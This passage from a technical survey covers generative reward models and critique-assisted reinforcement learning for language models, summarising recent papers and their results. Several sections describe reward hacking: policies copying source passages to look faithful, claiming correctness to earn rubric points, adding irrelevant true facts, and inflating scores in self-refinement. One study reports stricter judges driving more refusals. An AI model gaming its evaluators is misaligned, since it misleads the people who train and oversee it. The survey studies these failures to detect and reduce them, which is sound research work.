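| Wins against 8 anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
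| Wins against 8 anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

Ranking did better than verdict probabilities on every benchmark. Language models graded the three chat benchmarks, and the study had no human evaluation, but MATH-500 has an answer key, so its results are a useful check.

Ranking also uses more judgments per answer, so Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC, using 3-billion-parameter judges. On AlpacaEval2, RRC still scored higher, with 36.4 using wins within the group and 35.8 using anchors, compared with 32.8 for the probability method. On MATH-500, its lead shrank to between 0.4 and 1.2 points, or two to six problems. RRC's advantage on chat therefore seems to come from the ranking itself, while much of its advantage on maths may come from extra computation.

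Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, more than twice the 28 needed to compare the answers with each other, although the paper describes anchors as the version that needs less computation. Anchors save judgments only when there are fewer than half as many of them as answers. The reported training times nevertheless favour anchors, so a team should time both versions on its own hardware. Adding anchors improved the results up to a point, but performance levelled off or dipped slightly with 256.

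### Judges in company training runs

Companies report using generative judges where they have no answer key, and the judges rest on quite different kinds of human data.

The shopping platform Taobao has used a judge's score to train its shopping assistant. *E-GenRM* (Zheng, 2026) describes the judge, a 27-billion-parameter model that learned from customers' behaviour in the app. Nobody had to label answers to supply this training data. The judge was rewarded for correct preferences and for factual claims backed by evidence. It was right on 87.4% of pairs in the project's own test, about 7 points more than the best alternative. In a 14-day trial with real customers, the assistant trained with it made small gains, increasing the rate of effective help by 1.39 percentage points and satisfaction by 2.33.

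In *LM as RM*, researchers at Meta used less human data. They trained a judge by reinforcement learning on synthetic judgments, then used its verdicts to reward a policy. DeepSeek relied much more on human data to build the proof verifier that supplied rewards for its proof-writing model, using mathematicians' scores for both proofs and the verifier's own analyses.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

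Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores poorly predicted how well a reward model worked in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied the same problem with generative judges and creative writing.

The researchers started with pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, called Gold, on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Gold then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges. They used supervised training for verdict-only judges, which output just "A" or "B", and GRPO for reasoning judges, which write their reasons before the verdict.

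The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Training with GRPO improved the 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Imitating a larger model's reasons raised it only to 64.7%, and a version of STaR raised it to 60.7%.

The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained on the result with DPO. This method is called online DPO because the stories always come from the current policy. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of stories for Gold to compare with those from other policies and other stages of training. They converted Gold's verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

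The verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows its lead in Elo points.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the verdict-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
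| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight reflect only uncertainty about the ratings. They don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs, because each setting had only one run per judge.

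The case in which both the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters shows how a policy can get worse while its reward rises. With the reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 Elo at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating by the reasoning judge itself rose from 1,808 to 1,971. A team that watched only the training judge would have concluded that the policy was still improving. With the verdict-only judge, the policy peaked at 961. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so their 158-point gap differs from the 135 in the table.)

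The trained judge's policy finished with a rating of 501, lower than the 542 of a policy that used an untrained reasoning judge. But ten steps earlier it had led by 577 to 414, so single ratings are noisy. Across all eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

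### Is the reasoning to blame?

The experiment doesn't show that writing reasons makes a judge worse at training policies, because the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the other judges with supervised training. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize, but didn't test, that the reasoning judges therefore learned reasons that led to the right verdict on Reddit stories but were unreliable on the policy's stories.

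Using Gold as the reference is a bigger problem. Gold is a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges, so the verdict-only judges may share its preferences. Gold was also trained on human-written stories, and nobody checked whether its preferences still matched human ones on stories written by the trained policies.

A follow-up used a different judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, to compare the policies at their peaks. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. It won 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

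Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and it can't show which kind of judge is better. But the leads Gold gave in these two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply about 60 wins in 80, far more than 42. Some of the verdict-only advantage probably reflects Gold's preferences, though the follow-up also used different instructions and presented each pair in only one order.

A policy could also get high ratings while repeating itself across stories. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak. Gold compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't detect repetition across prompts.

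Other results from the study don't depend on comparing the two kinds of judge, though they still rely on Gold. A reasoning judge trained for 250 steps was less accurate than the same judge trained for 300 (79.2% against 82.3%), but it produced a better policy. Larger verdict-only judges produced better policies even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of its own size and at 1,719 with one of 14 billion parameters. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

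An accuracy figure also doesn't show which pairs a judge gets wrong. For a story pair, let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy favours the better story than its frozen reference copy does, measured in log-probability. If the judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the DPO loss changes by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\, \nabla \Delta$$

so each mistake pushes the policy in a direction that depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can have very different effects. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but if a judge always prefers a certain kind of opening, its mistakes all push the same way.

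A team choosing a judge should try several in short training runs, including a verdict-only judge and some earlier checkpoints, and have people compare the resulting answers.

### How policies learn to please a judge

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without any information about it. The policy samples many answers, and training reinforces whichever score well, including those that score well for bad reasons.

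In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) studied policies that answer questions using retrieved documents. Judges often grade such answers without a reference answer, for example by checking whether the documents support each statement. Nagori trained policies with measures of word overlap that stand in for the judges' criteria and take little compute, and the policies learned to copy passages from the documents. A copied passage is fully supported by its source, even if it doesn't answer the question.

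On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the original policy was right 51% of the time and the trained policies averaged 21%, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Copying did less damage when a policy gave its answer first, because the reader still got the answer along with some clutter.

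The study trained with stand-in rewards rather than a judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show that training with a real judge would also lead to copying. It does show that the copying could go undetected, because a judge of this kind would rate the copied text as highly faithful. The popular RAGAS Faithfulness measure also returned no score for 28–41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original policy's answers. The average score leaves these answers out, so a team that looks only at the average wouldn't notice how many are missing.

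Rubrics have similar weaknesses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high rubric scores by claiming to be correct. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a language model regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a policy trained with a reward for supported claims learned to add true but irrelevant ones. Its accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on one set of factual questions but dropped sharply on another, TruthfulQA.

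A judge without an answer key can be exploited even on tasks with definite answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can easily exploit language models that grade maths but haven't been trained as judges. When the answers to maths problems are known, a team should grade against them.

### Penalties, stricter judges and evidence checks

Penalising an unwanted behaviour can make it worse. Nagori tested two fixes for copying, separately and together. With a fix that cleaned up the outputs, the copying rate was 0.27. A capped penalty for bad formatting raised the rate to 0.99. After adding a penalty, a team should therefore measure the behaviour itself, since the reward may improve while the behaviour gets worse.

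*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that making a judge without reference answers stricter cut the share of wrong answers from 31% to 2% for a Qwen policy and from 18% to 0.4% for a Llama policy. However, both policies refused to answer more often. Adding more judges doesn't reliably correct a strict judge's mistakes, because most of the other judges also rejected 61–88% of the right answers that any one judge rejected.

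*OPD Before RL* requires the judge to quote the part of the answer that meets each criterion, and then checks the quotes. This makes it harder for a policy to earn points for content that isn't there. But the whole drop from 0.83 to 0.42 occurred when the judge regraded the answers under the new, clearer instructions, before the quotes were checked.

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the judge is more reliable, but it also limits improvement. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a verdict-only judge, the policy trained with the weakest of five penalties was the best, peaking at 1,122 Elo, while the one trained with the strongest peaked at about 378. If the policy gets worse, a team can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, provided it measures quality with something other than the training judge.

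That measure should be as independent as possible. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* points out that the score used in training is bound to rise, so it can't show whether the policy improved. The researchers checked their gains with two other judges, one from a different model family.

### REFORM: searching for the reward model's mistakes

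A team can also look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a scalar reward model to find that model's own errors.

To find good answers that score too low, REFORM starts with a policy that normally writes good answers. At each step, it takes the policy's $k$ most likely next tokens and chooses the token $t$ that minimises

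$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term steers towards a low reward, and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens.) The result should be a good answer that the reward model dislikes. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM does the reverse, using a policy trained on preferences with the labels swapped.

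The method starts from the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, since earlier work found these especially influential. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, for example by scoring the new good answer below the original bad one. The researchers then add these corrected pairs to the original data and train a new reward model on the combined set.

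The researchers tested REFORM on two datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. They used a language model to alter the test answers by lengthening them, repeating harmful phrases, and capitalising or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for the REFORM reward models than for ordinary ones. REFORM also maintained accuracy on unchanged pairs and the quality of policies trained with its reward models.

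These results may not carry over to generative judges. REFORM scores every candidate token, which is practical when a score takes one forward pass. With ten candidates per step, a generative judge would have to write 2,000 judgments for a 200-token answer. A version that needs fewer judgments would sample complete answers, keep the ones the judge scores highest, and have people look for bad ones among them. People would also catch cases in which the new answer isn't as good or bad as REFORM assumes. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding human labels for this reason, but didn't add them because of the cost.

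### Updating the judge as the policy changes

REFORM corrects a reward model once, but the policy keeps changing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states during training, so that it can adapt to these changes without full retraining.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old human labels but changes how much each one counts. The weights depend on the ratio

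$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the labelled answers. An answer that the current policy is three times as likely to write has a ratio of 3. Retraining the reward model with these weights after every few policy updates clearly improved results on summarisation and chat. It can't help with a new kind of answer that the old policy never wrote, however, because there are no old labels to reweight. A policy that has discovered a new trick produces exactly such answers.

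*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on the policy's current answers without new human labels. This keeps the reward model's training data up to date with the policy's output. But if the reward model already gives high scores to a bad habit, those scores can't be used to detect the mistake.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that a limited labelling budget goes further when people compare new answers during training than when they label a fixed dataset in advance. It doesn't test this with an experiment. The gains from reweighting support the claim only indirectly, by showing that it helps to match the labels to the current policy.

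A team can use the labels it already collects in regular human checks of current answers to test whether retraining improves the judge. If the judge agrees with people less often than at the last check, the team can add half of the new labels to the judge's training data and compare the retrained judge with the old one on the other half.

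## Using critiques while the policy is being trained

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a hard problem if all its sampled answers are wrong. A critique can help the policy write a correct answer, and several recent methods use these answers to train the policy to solve such problems without a critique.

### One training step

The policy samples several answers to a prompt, a critic writes a critique of each one, and the policy uses each critique to revise the corresponding answer. A program or a judge scores both the original answers and the revisions, and GRPO updates the policy on all of them. After training, the policy answers in a single attempt without the critic.

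Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to a maths problem. Their rewards are all 0, so their advantages are 0 too. The policy then revises each answer once, and two of the revisions are right. Pooling all eight answers into one group gives a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The two correct revisions get an advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong answers, including all four first answers, get −0.58. If the revisions formed a separate group, the first answers would still get an advantage of 0.

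Critiques are most useful when revisions succeed much more often than fresh attempts. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries but its revisions succeed once in ten, replacing four of the eight fresh answers in a group with revisions lowers the chance that all eight fail from 92% to 63%.

### Learning to answer without the critique

The policy writes each revision with a critique in its context, but after deployment it receives only the prompt. If the training update keeps the critique in the context, the policy learns to revise well, which may not improve its first answers.

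The alternative is to remove the critique and treat the revision as a first answer, but this distorts GRPO's probability ratio. The policy then learns least from the words it most needed the critique to produce. Suppose a critique points out a missed case, and the policy gives a word in the corrected argument a probability of 60% with the critique and 2% without it. The ratio for that word is 0.02/0.6, or about 0.03. A word that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it counts about 30 times as much in the update.

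Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, replace the ratio for revisions with

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1}$$

where $\pi$ is the token's current probability without the critique. A token's influence on the update is then $0.1\,\pi/(\pi+0.1)^2$ times its advantage, which is largest when $\pi$ is 10%.

GOLF, a method from *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, March 2026), also takes into account how likely the token was with the critique. It divides the token's probability without the critique by its probability with it, and applies the same formula to the result. The table compares the influence of four made-up tokens at the start of an update.

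| Token in the revision | Probability with critique | Probability without | Plain ratio | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique made it likely | 60% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Unlikely either way | 2% | 2% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Likely either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Makes sense only as a reply | 90% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

GOLF and Critique-GRPO both give almost no weight to text that makes sense only as a reply to a critique, such as "You're right, I missed a case". GOLF gives the most weight to words that the critique made more likely. Critique-GRPO can't distinguish those words from ones that were unlikely with or without the critique.

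### What Critique-GRPO gains

Critique-GRPO samples seven answers and generates revisions only if all seven are wrong. It then adds one revision to the group, a correct one if there is one. Training became unstable when revisions made up a larger share of the group. Because the method revises so selectively, it took only 2% more computing time than GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6% more on an 8-billion-parameter one.

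The clearest evidence for critiques comes from problems that a model still fails after ordinary training. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. When GPT-4o criticised the failed answers step by step, the model solved 55% of these problems at least once. When it was told only that its answer was wrong, it solved 7%, and adding the correct final answer didn't help.

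The next table shows average accuracy over eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge, after training on 4,000 problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant without critiques | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Training with critiques that contained only the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect." achieved more than 40% of the gain on Qwen2.5 and about as much on Qwen3. Part of the rest may have come from the policy learning GPT-4o's solutions. However, Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it trained with its own critiques, so it didn't need critiques from a stronger model.

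The size of the gain is uncertain because, on Qwen2.5, more than four-fifths of the 4.4 points came from two competition sets with 70 problems in total. The model solved 25 of 40 problems in one set, up from 16, and 6 of 30 in the other, up from 4. The 3.1-point gain attributed to reweighting in the ablation depends on the same two sets to a similar extent.

### GOLF: learning from several failures at once

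GOLF puts all the failed answers to a prompt, with their critiques, into one request for a better answer. One attempt may have the right set-up and another the right final step, and the policy can combine them. If the group's average reward is very low, GOLF replaces one failed answer with a successful revision. It also trains the policy on the revisions as a separate group, with the failed answers and critiques in the prompt, so that the policy gets better at using feedback.

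Huang and colleagues reran Critique-GRPO and sampled eight answers per test question, which makes scores on small competition sets less noisy. On three of these sets, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.2% with GRPO, 57.0% with Critique-GRPO and 60.3% with GOLF. They used short critiques based on the answer key instead of step-by-step ones, so the rerun doesn't test Critique-GRPO at its best.

GOLF also works with a judge's score as the reward. On open-ended tasks graded by GPT-4o, it averaged 69.3 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.0 for Critique-GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reported lead was larger, 50.2 to 40.9, but one of GOLF's six scores looks wrong. The results table lists 69.7 for a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, while the text reports a 12.7% improvement over a baseline of 43.2, which implies about 48.7. Averaged over the other five scores, the lead is 5.9 points instead of 9.3.

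Removing either source of feedback made the results worse. On open-ended tasks, performance fell by 18.9% without critiques and by 12.2% without the other failed attempts. On maths, it fell by 4.9% without critiques and by 6.6% without the other attempts. A team without a good critic can therefore get some of the benefit by showing the policy its own failed attempts.

The paper reports that GOLF is 2.2 times as sample-efficient as ordinary training, measured in training steps. On AlpacaEval, GOLF reached the baseline's final score in 80 steps, while the baseline took about 180. But each GOLF step samples revisions as well as first answers, in equal numbers, so counting all sampled answers instead of steps could remove most of the advantage.

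A team that plans to keep using a critic after deployment has another reason to train the policy to revise its answers. When Llama-3.1-8B could see the checklist while revising its answers on part of RefineBench, it met every item 57.1% of the time after training with GOLF, compared with 42.8% after training with GRPO.

### Reagent: one evaluator for critiques and scores

A generative reward model can supply both the critique and part of the reward. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained an evaluator that reads an agent's whole attempt at a task, including its searches and other tool use. The evaluator writes an analysis, a short critique for the agent and a score from 0 to 1. Their agent, Reagent, receives a reward of

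$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{score}}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ depends on whether the final answer is right. In the full version, the agent also makes a second attempt after reading the critique, and GRPO pools both attempts as in the worked example. The update keeps the critique in view for the second attempt, so any benefit to first attempts has to carry over from better revising, or from the first attempts in the same pool.

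The agent and the evaluator both started as Qwen3-8B. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The last column shows the average across all 12 tests in the study.

| Version | GAIA | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 43.4% |
| Untrained, one revision after a critique | 25.2% | 49.1% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 34.0% | 52.3% |
| Trained with the evaluator's score | 36.9% | 55.9% |
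| Trained with the score and critiques | 43.7% | 58.1% |

On GAIA, critiques seem to add more than scores, but the study used only 103 of its tasks. The score helped the agent solve three more of them, and the critiques another seven. Over all 12 tests, the score added more than the critiques did, 3.6 points compared with 2.2.

Comparing the 25.2% with the 43.7% can't show whether critiques are more valuable in training than at inference. An untrained model scored 25.2% with a critic and a second attempt, whereas the model that scored 43.7% had supervised training and reinforcement learning and answered on its own. A fair test would also give critiques at inference to the model that scored 34.0%.

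It's also unclear whether the trained versions had the same sampling budget. Fan and colleagues list eight samples per question but don't say whether the full version used eight first attempts and eight revisions, or eight attempts in all. If it used 16, some of its lead over the score-only version may come from training on more attempts.

One of the paper's examples shows why the budget matters. The agent had to work out how many hours each of four painters worked if each did 9 hours a day for 21 days. It wrongly divided 189 hours by four. The critique didn't mention the division; its only objection was that a piece of code had printed nothing. The agent's second attempt was still correct. The paper presents this as a successful critique, but a second attempt without one might also have been correct.

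GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, labelled the evaluator's training data without human labellers. It wrote the analyses, critiques and scores for 28,000 supervised examples and another 90,000 for reinforcement learning. The correctness reward still depended on questions and answers from public datasets.

### Matching the number of samples

VerRec (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *More Than a Score*) applies a similar method to product recommendation and controls for the number of samples. The policy predicts the next product that an Amazon customer will buy. A language model then plays the customer, using the customer's past reviews, and explains what is wrong with the suggestion. The policy suggests another product, and GRPO trains the policy on both suggestions, with Critique-GRPO's reweighting for the revised one.

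A baseline trained on the same total number of suggestions without feedback needed about 1.9 times as many steps as VerRec to reach the same reward on phone accessories. But VerRec took 1.47 times as long to train for the same number of steps, so it saved at most about a quarter of the time. Removing the feedback while keeping the number of suggestions also lowered accuracy, so the gain can't come only from the extra samples.

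The content of the feedback mattered too. Telling the policy only whether the customer liked a product was about as good as no feedback, and giving it another customer's comments on the same product was worse than none. In a similar test, *Critique-GRPO* swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, and training became unstable.

### ECHO: keeping the critic up to date

The policy's mistakes change during training, so a critic may keep giving advice the policy no longer needs. To avoid this, Li, Jiang and colleagues (*No More Stale Feedback*, 2026) updated the critic and the policy together on every batch, whereas the TAISCORE researchers trained them in turns.

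Their method, ECHO, starts with one attempt at a task and its official score. The critic reads both and writes eight critiques, and the policy makes a new attempt after each one. The policy's reward is the score of the new attempt. If $s_0$ is the first score and $s$ the new one, the critic's reward is

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s + 0.1}$$

The formula is meant to reward small improvements to attempts that are already good. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 receives a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 receives 0.05. But all eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so GRPO cancels the effect of its score, $s_0$. The formula still enlarges differences between high scores within a group. If four new attempts score 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, it increases the gap in advantage between the last two from 0.32 to 0.87. If every score were 0 or 1, the formula would not change the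 advantages.

The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy in simulated online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and web research (DeepSearch).

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| ECHO, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

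The policy did much worse on SciWorld with a frozen critic than with no critic. This is good evidence for training the critic, but weaker evidence that critics become stale, because the frozen critic appears to be the original model, which was never trained as a critic. The training curves support staleness a little better, because the WebShop run with the frozen critic did well early and then fell behind. A direct test would train the critic for half of the run and then freeze it.

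To check whether the critiques helped, the researchers also had the policy repeat each task without one. They averaged the scores of eight new attempts under each condition and subtracted the score of the first attempt.

| Stage of training | WebShop, no critique | WebShop, critique | SciWorld, no critique | SciWorld, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.8 | +6.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Middle | +0.6 | +5.4 | +0.4 | +3.7 |
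| Late | +0.2 | +7.5 | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Trying again without a critique barely helped, so the critiques clearly changed what the policy did. Two things may inflate their effect. The critic had access to the official score, which usually isn't available after deployment. ECHO also updates the policy only on attempts made with a critique, so the policy may do better simply because it was trained on that kind of prompt. A stricter control would replace the critique with a fixed sentence of general advice. On RL4F's sorting task, such a sentence worked as well as the trained critic.

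ECHO took 11–25% more time than GRPO, depending on the environment. Most of the extra time went into the new attempts, which have longer prompts.

### Critiques that leak the solution

A critic can raise the success rate of revisions by revealing the answer. *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case by showing the policy the correct answer to each problem during training. Training accuracy rose sharply, but accuracy on new problems was no better than with GRPO, because the policy had learned to use an answer that it wouldn't have in the test.

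Critique-GRPO removes the critique before the update, which keeps the policy from learning to copy from its prompt but can't ensure that its reasoning is sound. A policy that has been shown the answer can write a faulty derivation that ends in the right number and get full marks when graded against an answer key. One of the GPT-4o critiques printed in *Critique-GRPO* outlines the correct method and states the final answer. In those experiments, however, revealing only the final answer made little difference, averaging 45.3% compared with 44.6% for critiques that only called the answer wrong.

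Other methods use the critic's instructions to try to prevent leaks. Reagent's evaluator must not give the answer or hint at it. ECHO's critic may make at most two suggestions about general strategy and may not refer to specific text in the attempt.

LANPO goes further by having the policy review its earlier attempts without any information about whether they were right, and then try again. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model answering in one attempt averaged 44.3% on four maths tests, compared with 42.8% after GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.0%, compared with 62.3%. A later version of the paper, *Bootstrapping Language and Numerical Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, reports gains on coding as well. But in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which proposes a competing method, LANPO scored 37.9% on a set of code-reasoning problems, while ordinary reinforcement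 learning scored 41.4%. Removing information about correctness to avoid leaks may therefore also remove much of what makes a critique useful.

A team can check whether critiques leak answers by measuring how much of each revision repeats its critique, as Gandhi and colleagues did for code. It should also track the policy's accuracy on new problems without the critic. If revisions keep improving during training but that accuracy doesn't, the policy is probably relying on the critiques.

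### Superficial edits and rising scores

A revision can also respond to a critique without fixing the fault. ECHO used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each new attempt resolved the problem the critique named. About 75% did early in training, rising to 95% on WebShop and 90% on SciWorld by the end. These figures exclude cases that Gemini found unclear, so the true rates may be lower. Critiques also became more specific during training, which should make superficial fixes easier to spot.

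Superficial edits do the most damage when the evaluator that asked for them also gives the score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same language model as an editor that revised essays and an evaluator that commented on and rated them. Over repeated rounds, the ratings rose while the quality as judged by people stayed the same or fell. The model wasn't trained during these rounds, so the editor must have adapted to the evaluator only from the comments and ratings in its prompt. The severity of the problem depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the editor and evaluator shared.

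Training can make such habits permanent. A policy trained on scores alone has to find an evaluator's weaknesses by trial and error, as the policies in the previous section did, but a critique can state directly what would earn a higher score. If an evaluator overvalues headings, for example, its critiques will recommend headings, revisions that add them will score higher, and GRPO will train the policy to write headings from the start.

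An answer key limits this only when some answers in the group are right and others wrong. Under Reagent's formula, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.3 and a right one at least 1, so the evaluator's score can't rank a wrong answer above a right one. But suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and the evaluator gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The evaluator alone then determines the update, and its 0.3 weight doesn't reduce its effect, because GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation. The advantages come out as −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. A biased evaluator therefore has the most influence on all-wrong groups, which are the ones teams want critiques for.

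Later studies offer only indirect evidence of how often this happens in training. Reagent's results improved as the weight of the evaluator's score rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, then declined slightly at 0.5. The evaluator's mistakes could explain the decline. Li and colleagues warn that a biased scorer would mislead both ECHO's critic and its policy, since both learn from the scores. Their tests used the environments' official scores, so they don't show how well ECHO works when a language model does the scoring.

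A team can reduce the risk by using separate models for critiques and scores, and by hiding the critiques from the scoring model. It should also have people compare first answers with revisions at several points in training, without telling them which is which. If the scoring model rates revisions above first answers much more often than people do, the team should stop training on the revisions until it finds out what the model is rewarding.
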